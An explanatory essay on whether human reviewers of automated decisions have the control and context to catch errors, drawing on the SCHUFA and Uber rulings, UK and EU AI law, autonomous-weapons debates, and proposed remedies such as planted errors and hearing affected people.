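A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It said the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

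The Wiesbaden judges noticed that she might get an explanation from neither company. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), whose *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision.

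Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies the uncertain question in the SCHUFA case as whether calculating a credit score is itself a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR. Nobody disputed that refusing credit falls under Article 22 or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so that the score plays "a determining role". It reasoned that, under a narrower reading, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

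The bank employee did not have the reasons behind the score, and so could not tell whether a low number came from an unpaid debt or from a wrong entry of the kind OQ suspected. The employee may know things that SCHUFA does not, such as that the applicant starts a new job next month. But the judgment depends on how strongly lenders follow the score, not on what the employee knew.

This test is practical, because lenders keep records of whom they refuse, but it cannot distinguish a bank that carefully considers every file and nearly always finds a low score justified from a bank that considers nothing. People with low scores also tend to have other problems that would lead a human to refuse them. A regulator could separate the two explanations by comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, who are nearly identical. If the bank refuses 15 per cent of those a point above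 and 95 per cent of those a point below, the score determined the outcome. If it refuses 80 and 85 per cent, other facts explain most of the refusals. The CJEU set no percentage, and a case in which lenders followed the score two-thirds of the time would be much harder.

Because the score is a decision, SCHUFA can produce it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the people it scores can demand meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides an exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score, not how they create it. Legal duties now fall on the company that understands the score, even when a lender's employee makes the final decision, but the ruling does not make that employee better informed.

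### Two reviewers in Krakow

Uber had human reviewers, and their role looked substantial on paper. The company deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told the drivers that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that its ERAF software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision. According to Uber, internal protocols required them to examine facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

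On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned a lower court's finding that humans had taken part in Uber's decisions about drivers, according to Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), by Worker Info Exchange, which backed the drivers, quotes the ruling that the review by staff in Krakow was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it had not given the drivers a hearing. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and based its decision on that conversation.

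One of the four drivers lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made genuine human intervention plausible enough.

The other three could not supply the facts that only a driver would know. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber's systems flagged possible fraud when, for example, they classified part of a trip as an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. A closed road, or a passenger who asked to stop at a pharmacy, could produce the same location data. Reviewers in Krakow could not tell the difference from that data, but a phone call might have settled the matter, so distance was not the main problem.

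The Amsterdam judges found only that Uber had failed to show what its Krakow staff knew and how they had influenced the outcome. They did not establish that the staff were ignorant. An employer with excellent reviewers but no records could lose in the same way. This seems fair, because only the employer can produce the evidence. The missing evidence counted against Uber, whereas in the dispute over Lavender the lack of outside access left the conflict between the army's account and the officers' account unresolved.

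An interview is also an imperfect sign of a real review. A company could talk for five minutes with every driver it had already decided to dismiss, and a court that saw only the calendar entries might accept them as proof of a review. But an interview is harder to fake than a click, because the driver can testify about what happened in it.

### The price of a real reviewer

In the same group of rulings, the court ordered Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola to give drivers information about their algorithms. Metikoš reports that they had to disclose the factors the software considered and their weights at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could not withhold everything as a trade secret. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties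 in October 2023 after it failed to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

However, the Court of Appeal limited the right to this information to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human formally makes the decision but software plays a crucial part in it. Austria's data protection authority had granted one in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that appoints a competent reviewer avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain its algorithm. The person affected also loses the Article 22 right to give their point of view, although other laws may provide something similar. An employee whose manager actually reviewed the file may therefore be entitled to less information than a colleague whose manager never opened it.

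When Metikoš wrote, the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained no right to an explanation, but Article 86 of the final Act provides one. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty so far, fining Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The fine shows that authorities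 will enforce Article 22, but not how well they can judge a reviewer's work, because a total absence of reviewers is the simplest breach to establish.

Some decisions come too quickly for anyone to review one by one. Uber faces a collective claim, published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, that it breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. Judges had already found in the 2023 rulings that Uber's pricing system, taken as a whole, affects drivers considerably. If the claim succeeds, Uber could hardly comply by having someone approve every fare, so it would need a valid exception or a different system.

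The EU has since adopted a more direct rule for this sector. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Courts applying this rule do not have to ask whether a process was solely automated, but they will still have to decide when a human has "taken" a decision.

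### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now changed Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Weapons negotiators had already argued for a decade over the word "meaningful".

The Act also made failing the test less serious. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, replace a general ban on automated decisions with a framework that allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data. A company that fails the test has usually not broken the law by that alone, but it must inform people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a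 human look again if they ask. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, which could make the test more precise or simply weaker.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the human should:

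- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The human should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement, and a review after the organisation has applied a decision comes too late. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work long before any decision about a particular person. At the weapons talks in Geneva, however, the British delegate counted design and testing as forms of control. The two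 positions are compatible, because one concerns control over a weapon and the other involvement in a decision, but an official reading both would get different ideas of how early in the process the human's role may come.

The draft is much more specific than the word "meaningful" alone, and an inspector could check most of it from training records, job descriptions and timestamps. But its last criterion only requires the reviewer to consider the data on which the decision was based, which the system already had. In the ICO's own example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews that data before issuing a warning. The manager could satisfy every criterion without learning that the employee had agreed later starts with a supervisor, or that the clock was wrong. The draft requires someone to understand the system and the file,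 but doesn't require anyone to ask the employee before the warning is issued. The statutory right to respond would not apply afterwards either, because a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This may be because the phrase is vague, or because doing what it requires is costly.

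### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The GDPR applies when a decision affects somebody. The EU's AI Act starts earlier, by regulating how companies build and sell AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

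These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Systems for listed uses, such as employment and credit, must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

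Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible. If a welfare office uses software that gives each claim a fraud score, the provider must design the software so that the officer overseeing it can do the five things the article lists, from understanding the system to stopping it. One of the five is interpreting the output, so she must be able to find out whether a score of 82 is a probability or a rank.

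The provider must *enable* these abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can comply even if no officer ever overrides anything. Making officers aware of over-reliance may also achieve little, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received a clear warning about their AI and followed it anyway.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on security cameras with a database. Two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the system's logs must identify both checkers. This is the closest the Act comes to a complete rule, because it specifies who checks, how many of them, when, and how an inspector can verify this afterwards.

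But the rule has two weaknesses. National or EU law can drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if legislators consider it disproportionate. Also, the second person adds little unless she checks evidence beyond the same pair of photographs, such as whether the suspect was in the country that day. Uber also had two reviewers, and the court in Amsterdam did not consider their involvement sufficient.

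Under Article 26, the deployer, here the welfare office, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The authority requirement would have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides. "Support" could be read to include enough time per case, though the Act sets no limit on caseload. "Competence" could mean knowing the system, knowing benefit law or both. The preamble emphasises AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI works and what can go wrong, but does not mention knowledge of the overseer's field.

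The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened a broader duty. Until 2026 all providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 separately requires trained overseers, but only for high-risk systems.

### What the provider and the deployer each don't know

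The division of duties is reasonable, since a software company cannot supervise a welfare office, nor can the office redesign the software. But it also divides the knowledge that an overseer needs. The office's staff know the claimants but have little idea why the system gives one of them a high score, while the provider, which knows how the system was built and tested, has no contact with claimants.

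The provider informs the deployer mainly through the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Even accurate instructions can mislead an office whose claimants differ from the people in the provider's tests.

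In a hypothetical test, the provider runs its software on 10,000 claims, of which 200 come from seasonal workers. The software gets 4 per cent of ordinary claims wrong, but 30 per cent of those from seasonal workers, because their income changes from month to month. The overall error rate is

(9,800 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.30) ÷ 10,000 = 4.5 per cent

and the provider truthfully prints that figure in the instructions. An office in a farming district, where 40 per cent of claimants are seasonal workers, will see a very different rate:

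0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 14.4 per cent

The provider could not know about the farms, and nobody in the office could know that the model makes more errors when income is irregular. A separate error rate for seasonal workers would solve the problem, but the provider would first have to think of testing them as a group. Meanwhile, the officers expect an error in one of every 22 claims when the actual rate is one in seven, and reviewers who believe a system is reliable look things up less often.

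Deployers must also monitor the system, tell the provider about problems, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties work only if somebody discovers the errors. If most seasonal workers accept a wrong decision because appealing is too hard, the system will seem to the office to be working.

Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a system. They must describe who is likely to be affected and how they will organise oversight. The farming district could use this assessment to record what is special about its claimants. The office must send the results to the regulator, but the Act does not require it to share them with the provider.

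Logs, which automatically record a system's operation, are the closest thing to a shared memory. The deployer must keep those under its control for at least six months. They show what the system did, but except for remote biometric identification, the Act does not require them to show who reviewed the output, let alone what that person looked at or why she agreed. Six months is also short for decisions about benefits. Many of the Dutch families came forward years after the tax authorities stopped their payments, when a log kept for the minimum period would have been gone.

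| What an overseer needs to know | Who knows it at first | How it should reach the overseer | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system tends to fail | Provider | Instructions for use, training | Errors in groups that the provider did not test |
| What is unusual about the local population | Deployer | Impact assessment, monitoring | Problems that nobody reports, and links to the system's weaknesses |
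| What the system did in this case | The logs | Access to the logs | The reviewer's own reasons, and anything the deployer has deleted |
| Whether she may override | The deployer's managers | Formal authority under Article 26 | Informal pressure to agree |
| What happened to this person | The person affected | No route in Articles 14 or 26 | Possibly everything |

Credit scoring is a high-risk use, and a deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. In an arrangement like SCHUFA's, a scoring agency that runs its own software and sends banks only a number might be both provider and deployer. The agency would then have to assign a competent overseer, but its staff never meet the applicants, and the bank employee who does meet them might not count as an overseer. Regulators could read the definition of a deployer more broadly, but the text doesn't require them to.

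Technical standards are supposed to make Article 14 concrete. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The preamble to the 2026 amendment lists delays in preparing these standards and in setting up national authorities among the reasons for postponing the duties. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the same requirements, but these only explain how the Commission reads the law, and the CJEU can disagree.

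### Whether human control can become law

The European cases show that phrases about human control can become enforceable rules. On the same day, one court applied the same test to four drivers at one company. Three won and one lost, and the difference was a fact that outsiders could check. The legal phrase was about as vague as "meaningful human control", but the surrounding law settled what it left open. The GDPR binds the company that makes the decision, covers decisions about a named person, and makes the decision unlawful unless an exception applies.

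The weaker version of the objection is more convincing. Opposite verdicts on the same facts, trouble writing specifications and years without an established breach would all count against the wording, and all three have happened to some extent. The lower court and the appeal court disagreed about the Krakow team, but appeal courts also overturn findings of carelessness, and nobody concludes that negligence is meaningless. The French complaint that led to the 2026 fine dates from 2020 and concerned systems that, according to the regulator, had no reviewers to assess. The late standards are stronger evidence, because their writers have had to say what "effectively overseen" means for a product and have missed the legislators' deadline. But the standards bodies' procedures may have contributed as much to the delay as the difficulty of the phrase.

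Data protection law is also easier to enforce than weapons law. A dismissed driver knows what happened on the road and can sue a company that has to produce its records. The family of a tractor driver killed in a war zone usually does not know what happened and cannot sue the foreign army or obtain its records. The European rules therefore show that an open-ended phrase can work when it is backed by a claimant, an independent court and a burden of proof, but negotiators on weapons law have none of these.

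The same rules leave most of the context problem unsolved. Authorities can check that a reviewer existed, had authority and training, and acted before the decision took effect, but they can rarely check that she knew the relevant facts. The most direct legal way for her to learn those facts is through the affected person's right to give their side. Under the GDPR, that right belongs to people subject to solely automated decisions, and Dutch parents who tried to speak to the tax authorities often got no answer. The welfare office in the farming district could meet every duty in Article 26, with trained officers who have full authority to override the system, and still wrongly stop payments to seasonal workers whom no officer had to call.

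## Ways to bring control and context back together

The officer in the farming district can stop a payment but does not know that the claimant's income falls every winter, and the claimant, who does know, cannot stop the software. To bring control and context together, an organisation has to inform the person with control, or give some control to the person with the knowledge, while the decision can still change. Lawyers, psychologists and military ethicists have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in who learns something and when.

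### Limits set in advance

A commander planning an attack can study a valley for a week, while an operator approving a strike may have ten seconds. It therefore makes sense for the person who knows the situation to set limits beforehand, and for the machine to act only within them. The UN text lists such limits. Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that such limits can amount to meaningful human control even over "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or recall after launch.

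Wood compares such a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature all day without approving each burst of heating. Soldiers can limit a weapon in similar ways. They can choose the hardware, since a drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building. They can also choose the time and area, and require matching readings from several sensors before the weapon fires.

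In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a farm machine. A competent user keeps it away from farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander whose loitering weapon killed a tractor driver did neither. Setting the right limit required knowing the weapon's weakness and the farmers' habits, and the commander could have learned both before the launch.

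Wood also argues that software which only gives advice can erode control more than a weapon that fires by itself. The weapon's user has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits, and the machine then extends that person's will. With decision-support software, the recommendation comes first and the human may defer to it. This point about the order of events is a good one and fits what Abraham's sources said about Lavender, but Wood overstates it by calling this a difference in kind. A careless commander can launch a weapon with the settings from its last mission, and according to the same press reports, Unit 8200 set Lavender's criteria in advance. In both cases, someone set the limits early without looking at the people they would apply to.

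Oversight is harder when the situation changes after launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, calls this the context challenge. An attack is lawful only if the commander's assumptions about the target and its surroundings still hold when the weapon strikes. The duty to call off an attack on a civilian target also has little effect if nobody is monitoring the attack.

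Suppose the commander has learned from Wood's example and launches the weapon at night, after checking that nobody farms the valley in the dark. At midnight, shelling in the next village drives families onto the road in their tractors. The weapon targets loud, heavy vehicles, so it attacks the tractors. The limits were sensible when the commander set them, and the weapon stayed within them.

Wood would hold that the commander had control throughout, because "we can never have full control over outcomes". Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, yet nobody concludes that a soldier has no control over a rifle. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but it does not protect the families. A bullet is also in the air for only seconds, while a loitering weapon may search for an hour, and Wood accepts that users need to take more precautions as the time between launch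 and impact grows.

Boulanin and colleagues therefore combine limits on the weapon with control over the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area throughout the attack, and with supervision by a person who can intervene. Of these measures, only supervision would likely have saved the families once they were on the road.

Information also starts to go out of date before the launch. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that something important changes in the valley. The chance that the commander's picture is still right is then about 95 per cent after one hour, 74 per cent after six and 30 per cent after a day. A strict one-hour limit on the flight achieves little if the last reconnaissance took place the previous morning, so the limit should run from the time of that reconnaissance.

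*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes an "advance control directive" that would record what an autonomous system may do in a future operation. It is modelled on the advance care directive, a document in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. People with the authority to set these limits would write the directive with expert help and without time pressure, and would be accountable for the result.

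Devitt proposes that commanders learn how a system behaves through training, trials and simulation, well before anyone's life depends on it. Simulations would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could examine each step. They would speed up an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people could see its whole behaviour before their attention wandered. For a swarm, commanders would study the results of many simulated runs.

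Devitt offers a method but does not specify limits for any particular weapon, so there are no results to judge it by. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because patients write about their own bodies and wishes, which they know better than anyone, while commanders write about strangers in a place that may change. If a patient's illness takes an unforeseen turn, a doctor or relative can ask whether the patient would have wanted the treatment in these circumstances. An unsupervised weapon has nobody in that role. A directive could list events that end the mission, such as a column of vehicles leaving a village, but this works only for events that somebody anticipated and the sensors can recognise.

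### Conditions on the reviewer

If a person does review the system's output as it appears, the task is to make sure that this person can do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the four conditions that the EDPS later adopted. An overseer is effective only with all of them:

- Causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button gives this power, unless it is broken or the office ignores whoever presses it.
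- Epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. This can include knowledge of law, customs or culture, and it need not be perfect.
- Self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. A person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander does not have it.
- Fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the other three and do harm with them.

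Sterz and colleagues observe that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. If an organisation wants a reviewer mainly to have somebody to blame, but withholds the knowledge the reviewer needs, then on this account the reviewer is neither effective nor morally responsible.

The conditions also influence one another. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues on restricted options, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. The overseers without a choice may have known just as much, but the result suggests that if an office forbids overrides, its reviewers may also come to feel they know too little to object.

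An employer can improve reviewers' epistemic access by easing time pressure, choosing people with expertise in the field, and having them form their own view of a case before they see the system's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly reduced the machine's influence on their answers, although they liked the system less. Forming a view first also addresses Wood's worry about reviewers seeing the recommendation before they have considered the case. However, a reviewer who works out every case alone saves the office little time, so an office could reserve this measure for decisions that would do the most harm if wrong.

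In some jobs, a person's duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone. More information about the candidates may not remove that reason.

Reviewers can find oversight ineffective and frustrating even when they have all the material they need. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had a model solution, the answers and the AI's marks, and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective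 and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The study cannot show which strategy catches more errors because it had few participants and relied on their descriptions of the experience instead of testing their accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge condition into three questions that an organisation can ask separately: whether the relevant information is available to the overseers, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The earlier failures can be sorted quite well by these questions. In Minab, the people who approved the target did not use the system that held the information. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers reviewing Lavender's suggestions could have opened the raw intelligence but had no time to notice anything in it. Most of the American bail judges had extra facts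 on paper but misjudged what they meant. Connecting two databases might have helped in Minab but would not help the judges.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports in real time. A clinical safety officer, who reviews hundreds of reports, can see that the software keeps missing a certain kind of bleed and have the hospital suspend it for those patients. A compliance officer makes sure that the hospital follows the law and its contracts. The middle layer, which reviews many cases together, matters most for the farming district. No single officer there is likely to see that the software fails seasonal workers, because each sees only a handful of puzzling cases. Somebody who counts corrected decisions by type of claimant could see it within months.

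Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who decides what usefully revealed that two official overseers might each rely on the other. But filling in the template does not measure whether overseers prevent more harm, and neither Gaube and colleagues nor Sterz and colleagues specify how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" vague on purpose because a factory robot and an asylum decision have different requirements. An inspector would still need a figure or a comparison for each use.

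This remedy also becomes harder to sustain over time, because people learn a field by practising it and an office that hands the practice to software gives its staff fewer chances to learn. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. An office may therefore meet the conditions in its first year, when its officers have experience deciding claims themselves, but fail them in its tenth, when its officers have none.

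### Making the institution prove that its oversight works

A legislator can ask more of the organisation that wants to use the system, rather than of the reviewer. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others, such as a Canadian directive on automated decisions, stress that officials must keep their discretion. Green argues that such policies assume people can do the oversight they prescribe, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. Green also accuses agencies of using human oversight to shirk accountability.

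Green would replace this assumption with a two-stage procedure. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that its proposed oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency before the algorithm is used, whereas now critics usually have to prove that oversight failed after people have been harmed.

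The Dutch tax authorities would have found this procedure difficult. They would have had to give officials flagged applications with known answers, withhold the reasons for the flags as they did in practice, and count how many wrong flags the officials cleared. Either the officials would have done poorly, or the authorities would have had to start giving reasons. The hotline in Allegheny County might have passed, since its staff caught many of the faulty scores. The procedure is therefore not a ban on algorithms or human reviewers.

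The weakness of such a trial is also that the institution learns from it only before use. A trial in a city office would not reveal how the software treats seasonal workers in a farming district, just as the provider's test did not. Reviewers who know they are in a trial may also work more carefully than they will two years later. An agency would have to repeat the trial in each type of place where it uses the system, and whenever the system or the caseload changes. Small councils could hardly afford that alone, but they could share the work.

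Public approval also suits some institutions better than others. A welfare ministry can publish its trial, but an armed force will not publish how its staff choose targets. A parliamentary committee that meets in secret is a weaker check because it excludes the outsiders most likely to spot a mistake. Still, an armed force could carry out the first of Green's stages internally, which would produce evidence that its own commanders need.

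### Planting errors and recording overrides

Testing can continue after a system is in use. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organisations measure how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they override the system or pass a case upwards, and how many planted errors they catch. Planted errors are the best way to tell whether reviewers approve most outputs because the model is good or because the review is a formality.

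Managers learn most from such tests by varying where the evidence of the error can be found. The invented figures below are for a welfare office that plants 300 errors among real claims and removes the errors before any decision takes effect.

| Where the proof of the error is | Errors planted | Errors caught | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the reviewer's screen | 100 | 80 | Little more is needed |
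| In the claimant's file, which the reviewer has to open | 100 | 45 | More time, or judging the case before seeing the score |
| Only with the claimant or the employer | 100 | 5 | A duty to ask them |

The breakdown shows that the reviewers are attentive, short of time and able to see almost nothing outside the office. The overall result of 130 out of 300 would suggest only that they are mediocre.

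An office needs to plant enough errors to measure reliably how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 45 of 100 planted errors, their true rate probably lies within ten percentage points of 45 per cent. With only 20 planted errors, the margin is more than 20 points in either direction, and a manager could easily mistake luck for skill. An office can also plant only errors that somebody has thought of. A tester who has never heard of irregular incomes will not invent a case about a seasonal worker, so real complaints are a better source of test cases.

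Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that training people on a system's actual errors can help them recognise such errors later. This training teaches reviewers how the system fails, but nothing about the claimant whose case they are reviewing.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may avoid overrides they expect to have trouble explaining, even when one is needed. Kasneci and Kasneci want reviewers in high-stakes work to justify their decisions in their own words. If this applied to approvals as well as overrides, agreeing with the machine would no longer be the easier choice. The justifications would also leave a record of what the reviewer looked at, which a court could use. However, each case would take longer, and a bored reviewer could paste the same sentence into every form.

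### Asking the person affected

The person a decision concerns is often the easiest source of missing facts. The claimant knows why her income fell, and the Uber driver knows that the road was closed. Asking them gives the reviewer information the system lacks more directly than any other remedy does. The evidence for this remedy is thin and consists mostly of cases in which nobody asked. The Amsterdam judges gave weight to Uber's interview with one driver, but they did not measure whether interviews improve decisions.

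Checking with people before a decision takes effect can prevent more mistakes than hearing appeals afterwards. Green objects that when human review comes only after the decision, the person affected has to discover the mistake, understand it and find the strength to complain. Suppose the software in the farming district proposes to stop 1,000 payments, 144 of them wrongly. If the office stops them all, a fifth of the wronged claimants appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, the office corrects 23 mistakes. If officers instead try to call all 1,000 people beforehand, reach 70 per cent of them and correct 80 per cent of the mistakes they hear about, they prevent about 81 mistakes. At 15 minutes a call, this takes 250 hours, or about three hours for each mistake prevented.

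Some claimants will give a false explanation on a call, and an officer who believes it will continue a payment that should have stopped. The error condition applies to these reviews as it does to any other, but officers can also ask for a payslip to check the explanation.

People can supply the missing fact only if they know what the dispute is about, and the Dutch parents often did not. The right to be heard therefore depends on a right to be told the reason. Being heard also works less well for people who do not speak the language, do not open official letters or are afraid of the office, and some of them will be among those the software treats worst.

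Complaints can also reveal faults in the software if somebody collects them. If ten seasonal workers each ring a different officer, each will get a separate correction at best. A clerk who puts the ten calls together can identify the fault, and the deployer can report it to the provider. The workers then supply context for thousands of cases beyond their own.

### The remedies in two cases

Two of the worst failures show what each remedy can and cannot do. The families had the crucial facts in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, while the facts that mattered in the strike on the school in Minab had been recorded by an analyst and were visible to commercial satellites.

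| Remedy | Dutch childcare benefits | The school in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in advance | A rule that a score alone never suspends payments would have kept families' income going during the check | A maximum age for intelligence would have blocked the target until somebody looked again |
| Conditions on the reviewer | Officials with the reason for the flag would have known what to check | Staff who approved the target would have needed the analyst's note and recent images; the launch crew could have added little |
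| Proof by the institution | A trial before use would have shown whether officials could clear wrong flags | A trial with sites known to have changed could have exposed the unconnected systems |
| Planted errors | Sound applications with high scores would have shown whether officials approved them | A former base now in civilian use, entered as a test, would have shown whether anyone checked |
| Hearing the person affected | Parents could have supplied the missing signature | Nobody could ask the pupils; the civilian-harm team might have represented their interests |

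A hearing combined with a reason for the decision would probably have helped the Dutch families most, since it would have brought in facts that no official had. It would not have changed the harsh repayment rules or the pressure to make fraud detection pay for itself. Only Green's first stage comes close to addressing those problems, because it would have required a public justification of the whole scheme.

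In Minab the promising remedies apply weeks before the launch. A limit on the age of intelligence is attractive because a computer can enforce it even when nobody suspects a mistake. But on a day with more than 1,000 targets, it would have been an obstacle, and commanders would have been tempted to waive it. A planner could also have met the limit with a new photograph that nobody examined properly. If planners believed that a senior commander was at the site, as the UN mission reported, the football pitch in a recent image would also have shown them that they had to weigh the likely deaths of children.

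The civilian-harm team is the nearest military equivalent to a hearing, because its job is to ask who lives, works or studies near a target. It can't replace hearing from those people directly, but it can work without contacting them or getting their consent. If its review were mandatory for targets near towns, someone in the process would have a duty to look for these civilians, provided that the team had more than one member.

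### Uses that no arrangement can supply with context

None of these remedies seems to work for some uses of AI, and some governments, lawyers and campaigners conclude that those uses should be banned. Devitt notes that the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select human beings as targets. The argument from context is that a commander cannot know at launch whether a soldier will still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. A tank remains a tank throughout a one-hour mission, but a soldier becomes protected from attack the moment he drops his rifle and raises his hands, or is too badly wounded to fight. Nobody reviews the strike, no test beforehand can settle what a particular soldier will do, and he cannot appeal.

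Wood objects to standards so strict that they are a "ban in disguise" and, like Horowitz and Scharre, points out that they would prohibit accepted defensive systems. This objection is fair against a rule that claims to regulate a weapon while forbidding every use of it, but weaker against an open ban on one kind of target, which would still allow missile shields. Wood argues only that autonomous weapons can be under control, not that they are desirable, and thinks that some weapons, such as those that keep learning in the field, should not be used.

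A better objection is that refusing to use a weapon can also cause harm. Soldiers with rifles misread surrenders too, and a force without one weapon may turn to another that kills more bystanders. Opponents of a use therefore have to show that the machine would do worse than the alternative people would actually choose, not only that it lacks context. Nobody has comparative evidence from the field for weapons that target people. Those who favour a ban can reply that the side that wants to use the weapon should produce that evidence, as Green would require of a welfare agency.

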